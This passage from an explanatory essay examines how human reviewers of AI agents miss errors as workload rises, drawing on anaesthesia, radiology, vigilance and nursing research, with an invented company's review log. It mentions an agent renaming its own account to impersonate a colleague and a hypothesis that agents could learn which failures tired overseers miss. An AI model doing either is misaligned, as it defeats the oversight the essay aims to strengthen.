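Anaesthesia is a closer comparison than screen-watching for supervising skilled workers who mostly manage on their own. In the United States, an anaesthesiologist often directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once, moving between rooms while a nurse anaesthetist or another trained clinician stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) analysed 578,815 major operations at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017 to see whether patients did worse when the anaesthesiologist covered more rooms.

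Each operation's staffing ratio came from anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times. An anaesthesiologist who covered two rooms for the first half of an operation and four for the second half would count as covering three. The outcome was death within 30 days or one of six kinds of serious complication, such as a heart problem or an infection.

| Overlapping operations | Patients | Death or serious complication | Odds compared with 1 to 2 operations (95% interval) |
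|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

A further 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports that the odds of death or a serious complication were 10% higher with three to four operations than with two to three. The rate rises by 0.19 percentage points at the first step and 0.50 at the second, so the harm appears to grow faster as the load rises. Compared with one to two operations, three to four was associated with about one more death or serious complication for every 145 patients.

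Hospitals don't assign anaesthesiologists at random, so the researchers used propensity-score matching to make the groups comparable. They estimated how likely each operation was to have a particular staffing ratio, based on recorded facts about the patient, the operation and the hospital. They then compared operations that had similar likelihoods but different actual ratios. For example, if older patients at large hospitals are more likely to share their anaesthesiologist, matching compares them with other older patients at large hospitals.

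Matching can't adjust for factors missing from the records, which could bias the result in either direction. Sachin Kheterpal of the University of Michigan says in *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If anaesthesiologists take a fourth room mainly when their patients look likely to do well, for reasons the records don't capture, the true effect of the extra load is larger than 14%. If they take it because the whole hospital is short of staff that day, some of the harm comes from tired surgeons and busy wards, and the true effect is smaller. The same problem affects studies that link nurse staffing to patient deaths.

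The study also covers only certain types of major surgery and no more than four operations at once, the most that Medicare pays for at its rate for directing anaesthesia. Its results can't be extended to a supervisor with ten rooms.

The increase from 5.06% to 5.75% can't be compared directly with the 20-point fall in the camera experiment, because the two figures measure different things. Tickner and Poulton counted the events people missed, while Burns and colleagues counted patients who came to harm. Many of those patients would have had complications whoever was supervising, and a trained clinician was in the room throughout. If only one complication in ten depends on the anaesthesiologist's attention, such complications make up about 0.5 percentage points of the 5.06%, and an extra 0.69 points would more than double them.

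### Why some curves start flat

A simple explanation for the flat stretch is spare time. Each reviewer at the invented company has 6 hours a day and needs 6 minutes for a careful review, so they can handle 60 changes a day. Going from 30 changes to 60 uses up spare time and should barely lower the catch rate. At 90, they must either spend only 4 minutes on each change or leave 30 unread, and the overall catch rate starts to fall. This would mean that people watching nine prison feeds still had some attention to spare, while people watching 16 had none.

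Supervising several rooms creates a different problem, because two of them can need the supervisor at the same moment. Imagine that each operation needs the anaesthesiologist for 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. When one room calls, the chance that at least one of the others already needs them is

1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of rooms. This gives 10% with two rooms, 19% with three and 27% with four. A supervisor with four rooms is idle for more than half the day and still gets called to two places at once fairly often. There is no safe stretch at the start, because the second room already brings a risk that the first did not have.

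These are idealised models, and neither study tested them. They suggest that a person reading finished work that can wait should have a range of workloads over which their catch rate stays flat, if they have enough time and nobody presses them to clear the queue. There is probably no such range for a person who has to step in at the right moment.

### Reading speed and defects in code

Software engineers have studied how fast someone can read code before they start to miss defects. In one of the more careful studies, published in 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk used records from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which developers log their time and every defect they find. Developers reviewed their own programs before compiling and testing them, so the researchers could use the defects found later to estimate what share each review had caught. Across two sets of 371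 and 246 programs, faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects, even after the researchers adjusted for developers' ability. Reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code.

In 2006 Smart Bear, a company that sells code-review software, published a larger study of 2,500 reviews of commercial code at Cisco Systems. In 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how many defects each change contained. Reviewers may have read some changes quickly because the code was simple and had few defects.

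Both studies predate AI agents, and the developers in the first were reviewing code they had just written. Someone reading an agent's code also has to work out what it is for, so they may need to go more slowly. Even at the recommended speed, the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote would take 500 hours to read. At that speed, the invented company's reviewers could read only 20 lines in the 6 minutes they have for each change, or 45 at the speed above which Cisco's reviewers did badly. If the company's agents typically change 100 lines at a time, a careful review would take half an hour and each reviewer could do 12 a day.

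Reviewers who are short of time must either read every change quickly or read only some of them carefully. Suppose a reviewer has 90 changes, has time to review 60 carefully, and catches 80% of the errors in those 60. If the 30 unread changes are chosen at random, the reviewer will catch 53% of all errors. Reading all 90 at 4 minutes each is better only if the catch rate at that speed is above 53%. With 120 changes at 3 minutes each, it would have to be above 40%. A company should measure its reviewers' catch rate at these speeds before asking them to read faster.

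### What carries over to agents

The numbers don't transfer to agents, because nine camera feeds are not equivalent to nine agents, and 40 heart traces that each repeat roughly once a second have little in common with 40 different programming tasks. The shapes of the curves are more useful, though which one applies depends on what the reviewer is doing. Someone following agents live is in much the same position as a camera operator, and someone who steps in at critical moments is more like an anaesthesiologist.

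The comparison with heart monitoring probably makes people who oversee agents look better at catching errors than they are. Ventricular fibrillation looks unlike a normal heartbeat to anyone trained to read the trace, whereas an agent's mistake often looks like good work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed more than half of the silent defects, and those who fixed one had spent longer on the task, on average, than those who didn't. If finding plausible errors depends on having time to run a separate check, a hurried reviewer will start missing them first, while still catching the obvious ones. The average catch rate across all kinds of error could therefore stay nearly flat while the rate for subtle errors fell sharply.

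The workers also differ. A nurse anaesthetist is a trained professional who can call the anaesthesiologist when a patient deteriorates, which is a large part of why one anaesthesiologist can cover several rooms. Agents are much less reliable at calling for help. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, no agent flagged the problem. A supervisor who can't rely on being called has to keep checking, which takes up the time needed to oversee more agents.

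A suspicious event on a live camera may be over in seconds, but a reviewer can come back to text or code later or ask a colleague to look at it. Overload therefore first causes a growing queue, which is easy to measure, and lowers the catch rate only when reviewers start rushing to clear it. Reviewing later doesn't help if an agent has already made a payment, deleted something or sent a message.

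The catch rate can hold steady over a range of ratios and then fall, so a good result at one ratio is weak evidence about the next. If Tickner and Poulton had stopped at nine feeds, they would have found no drop in the catch rate from adding more. A company that compares 20 agents per reviewer with 40 and sees no difference has learned that 40 is probably acceptable for that work, but has no grounds for moving to 80. It would do better to include a ratio above the one it intends to use. For the invented company, adding a third ratio would lengthen the test from about ten weeks to about 15.

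## Rare errors, long shifts and habitual approval

Two teams can each have 20 agents per reviewer and enough time to read every change, yet catch very different shares of the errors. Their agents may make serious errors at different rates, such as one in every ten changes or one in every thousand. Their reviewers may work for half an hour at a stretch or all afternoon, and one team may have worked with its agents for so long that nobody expects to find anything wrong.

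### Rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, the share of targets people missed was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in experts doing their normal jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the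 cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The second session was also obviously a test, and no patient's treatment depended on it. People may read more carefully when they know someone is marking their answers, as the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues seem to have done. Evans and colleagues argue instead that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Rarity probably explains much of the 18-point gap, but perhaps not all of it.

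The effect can be much larger when a particular kind of target is very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like. Reviewers of agents' work have the same problem. Even if 1% of changes contain a serious error, a specific kind of error, such as an agent renaming its own account to impersonate a colleague, might turn up only once in 100,000 changes.

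### The threshold for flagging an error

Signal detection theory separates how well people can recognise an error from how readily they report one. It assumes that every item looks suspicious to some degree, and that items with errors look more suspicious on average, but that the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The threshold c is how suspicious an item must look before the reviewer flags it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Then

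hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is the same thing as the catch rate. Suppose the invented company's reviewers have a d′ of 2 and examine all 4,000 of the day's changes, 40 of which contain a serious error.

| Threshold c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught (of 40) | Sound changes flagged (of 3,960) |
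|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 34 | 628 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 28 | 265 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 20 | 90 |

The reviewers are equally good at telling errors from sound work in all three rows. At a threshold of 0, however, they raise almost 19 false alarms for every real error, and whoever has to deal with those will soon complain. Raising the threshold is a sensible response. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

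c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the prevalence. If half the changes contain errors and both mistakes cost the same, the best threshold is 0. At a prevalence of 1% it rises to 2.3, where reviewers catch only 10% of errors. A threshold of 0 makes sense at that prevalence only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and a threshold of 1 if it costs about 13 times as much. A company that has never told its reviewers how many false alarms it will accept has left each of them to guess this number.

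*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity produced a large shift in the threshold but no reliable change in d′, so people who miss a rare error are often able to recognise one. The small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests that the average is too high. The shift was larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right. Reviewers of agents' work rarely get this feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affected people in those experiments.

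Hasty responses and drifting attention, as well as a high threshold, can make people miss rare targets. In an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff (2007), many misses were hasty responses, and people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses to drifting attention in their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Both experiments used simple searches, but a short delay before an approved action takes effect would be an easy way to let people change their minds.

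Making errors rarer still improves safety overall, even if reviewers then catch a smaller share of them. If the company's agents had made errors in 10% of changes and its reviewers had caught 84% of them, 64 of the day's 400 errors would have got through. With 40 errors and a catch rate of 50%, only 20 get through.

Most attempts to counteract the effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including filming people as they search, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. Making targets less rare, as seeded errors do, did work. In one of their experiments, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68% to 76%, but in another, detection didn't improve for a kind of target that the researchers never planted. It isn't clear that planting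 targets works better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no advantage to planting.

### Long shifts

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report when it jumped two steps at once. These jumps happened about 12 times every half-hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. Detection fell after the first half-hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

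*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's own experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another early experiment, stopping for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced it. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In 1963, one pair of researchers concluded that people raise their threshold for reporting a signal as a watch goes on, and another pair concluded that people get worse at distinguishing signals from everything else. Klein and Feltmate point to a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the time. If so, a break may help tired reviewers, but telling them to flag more readily won't help much.

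The decline is probably not universal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which for most of them meant more than two hours without a 20-minute break. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, recalling 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case. Easier cases late in a session can't explain this, because in half of the trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

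Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work. Radar operators in 1944 got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who chose when to stop, up to a limit of an hour, did as well as those limited to 20 minutes, although signs of a decline appeared when bags came quickly. Among Norwegian radiologists, cancers found fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases, which looks more like a rising threshold for flagging a case than exhaustion.

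Radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they need, but people watching Mackworth's clock had only a moment to notice each jump of the hand. Watching agents live is more like watching the clock, so frequent breaks are a reasonable precaution. European Union rules already require airport screeners to take breaks every 20 to 30 minutes. The case for forcing breaks on people who read finished work at their own pace is much weaker, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers choose their own breaks.

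Approving an agent's requests is also self-paced, since the agent waits for an answer, but the evidence is less reassuring. In the coding study where testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic found that the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked through prompts fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers also had coding to do, whereas the radiologists' only task was to look for cancer.

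### Trust and lost practice

People check a system less closely when it has worked well for a long time, a habit known as automation complacency. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and others asked people to do two manual tasks from a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This problem disappeared when they had only the engines to watch.

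A reviewer with many agents always has something else to attend to, so a higher oversight ratio could make complacency worse even if the reviewer has enough time for each item. The 1993 result suggests that a simple remedy is to set aside time when reviewers only review.

In real work, mistakes caused by complacency are hard to distinguish from mistakes caused by the difficulty of the task. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined people who read mammograms after an AI system had read them. The readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. They may have trusted the AI's all-clear, but most of the missed cancers were small or subtle, and someone working alone might also have overlooked them. In the other 13 cases, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed it, so trusting the AI more would have helped.

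The loss of skill that Bainbridge described builds up over a longer period, through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill needed to check it. Mammogram readers avoid this problem because their job is to practise checking, and those in the English programme must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Clicking "approve" gives an engineer hardly any practice at programming. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI. This is plausible, but the paper offers no test of whether it helps people overseeing agents catch a larger share of errors.

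### Habitual approval

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is up from 93%, an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The rate covers only the requests that people still see, and many users have stopped receiving them. In the study that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request.

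An attentive user and a careless one can both have a 97% approval rate. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. Someone who refuses 84% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones will approve about 97% of all requests, and so will someone who refuses 14% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the safe ones.

Other figures suggest that people ration their attention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors in the plans, but people evidently read them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. It could also be partly a result of switching off permission requests, because users who do so can object only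 by interrupting. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

The planted commands are better evidence, because they were clearly dangerous and most testers approved them anyway. People stop reading the requests because agents are usually right, so the agents' accuracy doesn't show that people are still reading. Not reading may even be reasonable. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, finding the dangerous one takes about 28 hours. That is worth the time if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file.

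### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents causes much of this, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have less reason to exercise the attention and knowledge they need to oversee it, and a stream of requests gets them used to clicking "approve". They suggest that this could then affect the agents too. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a model, tired people will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers tend to miss.

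The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's testers did get worse within a session, and there is decades-old evidence that people monitor reliable systems poorly. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from people using AI for other things, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and describe no system in which it has happened. The English mammogram readers are a counterexample to the slogan, since they check thousands of mostly normal cases a year and don't get worse over a session. But their work is organised much as the paper recommends, with trained specialists, a second independent reader and control over their own breaks.

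Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act as part of a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the experienced users who interrupt more often may have adapted.

Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into a single review, and making sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. They acknowledge that people may dislike tools that make them think harder. They also suggest monitoring how long reviews take, because faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate may mean that attention is fading. In the English study, though, the average time per case fell from 74 seconds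 to 55 over 200 cases, and the experts found just as many cancers. A company whose reviewers speed up should check whether they still catch seeded errors before concluding that they have stopped paying attention.

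## What overloaded reviewers leave out

A reviewer who speeds up may be doing the same checks faster or skipping some of them. You can't tell which from the time spent on each review, and a falling catch rate doesn't identify the skipped check. Nursing researchers have studied a similar problem for 20 years. Nurses with too many patients leave some work undone, and in many countries they tend to skip the same kinds of work.

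### How researchers measure missed care

The nursing researcher Beatrice Kalisch used the term "missed care" in a 2006 study. She and two colleagues later defined it as any aspect of care that nurses omit or delay, in part or in whole. A painkiller given well after the patient needed it therefore counts as missed care. Other researchers write about "care left undone" or "implicit rationing". *The Association Between the Nursing Work Environment and Missed Nursing Care* points out that these terms aren't strictly interchangeable, partly because researchers use different questionnaires to measure them.

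*The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies and compared the main questionnaires. In the MISSCARE survey, nurses report how often everyone on their unit, including themselves, misses each of 24 kinds of care. RN4CAST, a large European study of hospital nursing, asked nurses which of 13 activities had been necessary on their last shift but left undone for lack of time. A Swiss questionnaire covers 32 tasks over the last seven working days.

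In RN4CAST, 88% of nurses in 12 European countries reported leaving at least one of 13 activities undone on their last shift. If a nurse had a 15% chance of leaving out each activity, independently of the others, they would still leave out at least one on 88% of shifts. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much care patients missed. The question also covered only activities left undone for lack of time. It excluded tasks that nurses skipped because they seemed pointless, so the answers can't show how often lack of time is the reason.

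### The tasks that nurses drop

Griffiths and colleagues ranked the tasks by how often nurses reported missing them, from 0 for the most often missed to 100 for the least. The median rank was 20 for planning and communication tasks and 65 for clinical tasks. In the RN4CAST surveys, nurses most often left out comforting and talking to patients, followed by educating patients and their families, and then documenting care. They least often left out treatments and procedures.

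Newer reviews describe a similar pattern. *Missed nursing care in acute care hospital settings*, which covers 31 studies in low-income and middle-income countries, found that nurses most often missed non-clinical work such as comfort and communication. *Missed Nursing Care Among Hospital Nurses in the Middle East* (Abdullah and Abu-Moghli, 2026), which covers 25 studies, listed patient teaching among the missed tasks, but also hygiene, mouth care and helping patients walk.

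Mouth care and walking are physical tasks, so the division between talking and treating doesn't fully explain what nurses leave out. Nurses may drop whatever nobody will notice straight away. For example, skipping a conversation doesn't leave a gap in the patient's chart, as missing an injection does. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that nurses may also be setting priorities for sound clinical reasons.

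### Patients per nurse and deaths

In a 2002 study, Linda Aiken and colleagues linked a survey of about 10,000 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals to the records of about 230,000 surgical patients. For each additional patient per nurse, a patient's odds of dying within 30 days were 7% higher. The odds of dying after a complication, which researchers call failure to rescue, were also 7% higher, according to The Truth About Nursing, an advocacy group.

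The University of Pennsylvania School of Nursing's *More surgical patients die when nurses' caseloads increase* reports that patients had a 31% greater risk of dying in hospitals with eight patients per nurse than in hospitals with four. This figure is the 7% increase per extra patient compounded over four patients (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31), so it isn't separate evidence that the eighth patient adds as much risk as the fifth.

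Later studies found similar associations. *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference* (Sermeus, Cullum and colleagues, 2016) reports the same 7% from RN4CAST. *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020) found 12% (plausible range 1% to 26%) in 68 public hospitals before Queensland limited nurses' workloads by law.

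Missed care could explain the deaths. With fewer nurses on duty, more time passes between checks of each patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure. If a patient starts to deteriorate, staff notice later and treatment may start too late. Inquiries into avoidable hospital deaths have often found that staff didn't measure these vital signs, recognise the early warnings or pass on abnormal results. In RN4CAST, one nurse in four said they didn't have time to watch patients properly.

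Most of the surveys suggest that nurses with more patients miss more care. Griffiths and colleagues found a significant association in 14 of the 18 studies, although seven of the 18 used overlapping RN4CAST data. Across 488 European hospitals, the odds of leaving care undone were 26% higher for nurses with more than 11.5 patients than for nurses with six or fewer.

Griffiths and colleagues calculate that 75% of nurses on the best-staffed English wards left something undone, compared with 89% on the worst-staffed. The difference looks much larger when expressed as odds, which were 66% lower on the best-staffed wards. The researchers conclude that most missed care can't be attributed to low staffing. Hiring support workers to help the nurses didn't generally reduce missed care.

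All 18 studies relied on nurses or patients to remember and judge what care was missed. A nurse who feels overwhelmed may report both a heavier workload and more missed care, which would create an association even if the care was the same. The two studies that asked patients rather than nurses had mixed results.

### Electronic records and bedside observers

*The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using time stamps. The study analysed nearly 2.9 million sets of vital signs from 32 wards of one English hospital over three years. After each check, the hospital's protocol set a time for the next one based on how abnormal the measurements were. The limit was 12 hours for a patient with normal results and much shorter for a very sick one.

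The researchers counted a check as missed if it was overdue by more than 67% of the planned interval, so a check due after an hour counted as missed after 100 minutes. Nurses missed 17% of all checks, and 44% of those that followed a high-risk score. Part of the difference comes from the definition, which gives a nurse 40 minutes' grace on an hourly check but eight hours on a 12-hourly one. Even so, the hospital fell furthest behind its own schedule with the patients who most needed watching. In the MISSCARE surveys, nurses had rated vital signs the second least likely to be missed of the 24 kinds of care.

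Staffing made little difference. Registered nurses provided an average of 4.75 hours of care per patient per day, and each additional hour was associated with a 1.7% lower rate of missed checks. At that rate, about a fifth more nursing time would reduce missed checks from 17.1% to about 16.8%, or three fewer in every thousand. The rate varied far more between wards, from under 6% to 45%. More hours from nursing assistants were associated with fewer missed checks overall, but not among the sickest patients.

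Nurses had other reasons for not following the schedule. They may have judged that a patient didn't need the check or preferred not to wake someone at night, and some patients were away having scans. The recommended intervals are based on expert opinion, so the nurses may sometimes have been right not to follow them. The true effect of staffing could also be larger than it looks if wards brought in extra nurses on their hardest days. Redfern and colleagues still doubt that missed vital-sign checks will work as an early warning of understaffing.

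Records can also fail to show who did the work. *Delivery of care in high mortality hospital settings* (Imam, Maina and colleagues, 2025) compared the care that 597 babies received in eight Kenyan newborn units with the care that national standards required. Nutritionists observed at the bedside for 1,848 hours. They were chosen because they understood hospitals but had less loyalty to the nurses. Nurses provided 32% of the required care. Other people, mainly nursing students and the babies' mothers, provided 36%, and nobody provided the remaining 32%.

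These units had between 19 and 72 minutes of nursing time per baby in a 12-hour shift. In an exploratory analysis, each additional hour of nurse and student time per baby was associated with babies receiving about three percentage points more of the required care. A hospital that recorded only whether each task was done would have put missed care at 32%, and wouldn't have known that unsupervised students and mothers were looking after unstable babies.

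### How strong the causal case is

The association between nurses' workloads and deaths has appeared in several countries and is unlikely to be chance. As in the anaesthesia study, though, unmeasured differences between hospitals, such as better equipment or more doctors, could explain part of it. It is even less certain that missed care explains the association. *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* (Recio‐Saucedo, Dall'Ora and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 14 studies. Several linked missed care to less satisfied patients, or to more falls, infections and medication errors, but the three that examined deaths showed no clear association.

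A later analysis of RN4CAST data from nine countries found that surgical patients were more likely to die where nurses reported more missed care. The University of Southampton's press release, *Missed nursing care due to low nurse staffing increases patient mortality*, presents this as cause and effect. The data can't establish that, because they compare different hospitals over a single period and don't follow any hospital as its staffing changes.

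Some researchers assume the link they set out to prove. Wieczorek‐Wojcik, Gaworska‐Krzemińska and colleagues (2020), in *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care*, concluded that more nursing hours prevent missed care and deaths on Polish medical wards, but they never measured missed care. Their estimate is also implausible, because it implies that one more hour of nursing per patient per day would prevent 6.8 deaths per 1,000 patient days, when these wards averaged only 6.2.

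A better test is to add nurses and see what changes. *Evaluating the effects of supplementing ward nurses on quality of newborn care* describes a plan to do this in Kenyan newborn units. Heavy workloads probably cause some missed care and some deaths, but nobody has yet shown how much of the harm comes from the missed care. In the English hospital, late vital-sign checks could explain only a little of the harm. Overstretched nurses may also be slower to act on bad results they have already seen.

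### Checks that developers shorten or skip

No equivalent of the MISSCARE survey exists for people who oversee AI agents. The closest evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of how 17 developers supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at the same large technology company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

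The reviewers rarely watched agents work. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. The lack of watching was partly by design, since they had divided the work into pieces that an agent could finish quickly and a person could check afterwards.

How carefully the developers checked the finished code depended on what it was for. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was comfortable "letting the agent just run wild". Skipping a check on a prototype may be sensible, so a count of skipped checks should allow for that.

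Many developers replaced a slow check with a faster one. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They looked at test results instead of the code, or skimmed summaries and function names. When the code used a tool they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had only just started using, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

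Each of these shortcuts misses a particular kind of error. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the supplied tests. Reading a plan wouldn't have revealed that an agent was about to rename its own account. Two agents may agree because they make the same mistake, as two reviewers do when both rely on the same misleading summary.

The shortcuts may be necessary, as Dhanorkar and colleagues argue, because nobody can follow everything an agent does, but that doesn't make them as good as the checks they replace. The researchers didn't measure how much work each developer had to review, so the interviews can't show how much of this was due to load. One developer said that following every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Others complained that they had to review all the code again whenever an agent fixed something, because the fix might have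 changed other parts. That repeat review is an obvious place for a busy reviewer to save time.

Nurses tend to drop planning, but many of these developers spent more time on it so that they would have less to review later. So a company can't assume that its reviewers will drop the same things nurses do, and has to find out what they drop.

### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "oversight saturation", in which agents do more than their reviewers can keep up with. Reviewers start to trust the agents too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually disengage. According to the report, this can happen long before any failure gets through.

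Suppose the invented company's reviewers stop reading agents' logs, and that reading the logs is the only way to catch an error that occurs once in 100,000 changes. At 4,000 changes a day, the error will occur about once every 25 working days, so the reviewers could see nothing go wrong for a month. Even then, the company would find out only if the error did visible damage.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking warning signs, including how long requests wait, how many each person approves per hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent or refer a case to someone else. If the load is too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The advice is sensible, but the report contains no measurements of how well it works.

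Some of the warning signs are also ambiguous. Reviewers who skip checks clear the queue faster, so waiting times improve. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, as the English mammogram readers showed. The report also recommends testing reviewers with known errors, which would reveal a fall in the catch rate but not necessarily its cause. To find out which checks reviewers are skipping, a company has to record each check individually.

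### A log of omitted checks

The invented company should start by listing the checks that make up a careful review. Its 6-minute review might consist of five checks, and each needs a deadline, such as the moment the change takes effect. The company can then record each check as done, late (done after the deadline) or omitted (never done).

Where possible, the reviewing software should make these records automatically by noting when someone opens a log or runs a test. Asking reviewers to tick boxes would rely on self-reporting, the main weakness of the nursing surveys. Reviewers should be able to mark a check as unnecessary and give a reason, because Redfern and colleagues couldn't separate justified omissions from the rest. The record should also name whoever did the check. If a reviewer asks another agent to do it, the company should count that check separately, as Imam and colleagues did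 with care given by students and mothers.

The company can then compare busy days with quiet ones. For example, ten reviewers might each receive 50 changes on a quiet day and 80 on a busy one. Reviewing 80 changes at 6 minutes each would take 8 hours, but each reviewer has only 6 hours, which leaves 4.5 minutes per change. The log might look like this (all figures are invented).

| Check | Minutes | Late, quiet days | Omitted, quiet days | Late, busy days | Omitted, busy days |
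|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the change | 2 | 2% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Compare it with the original request | 1 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Run a separate test | 1.5 | 4% | 10% | 10% | 62% |
| Read the agent's log for other actions | 1 | 4% | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| Write down the reason for the decision | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 8% | 20% |

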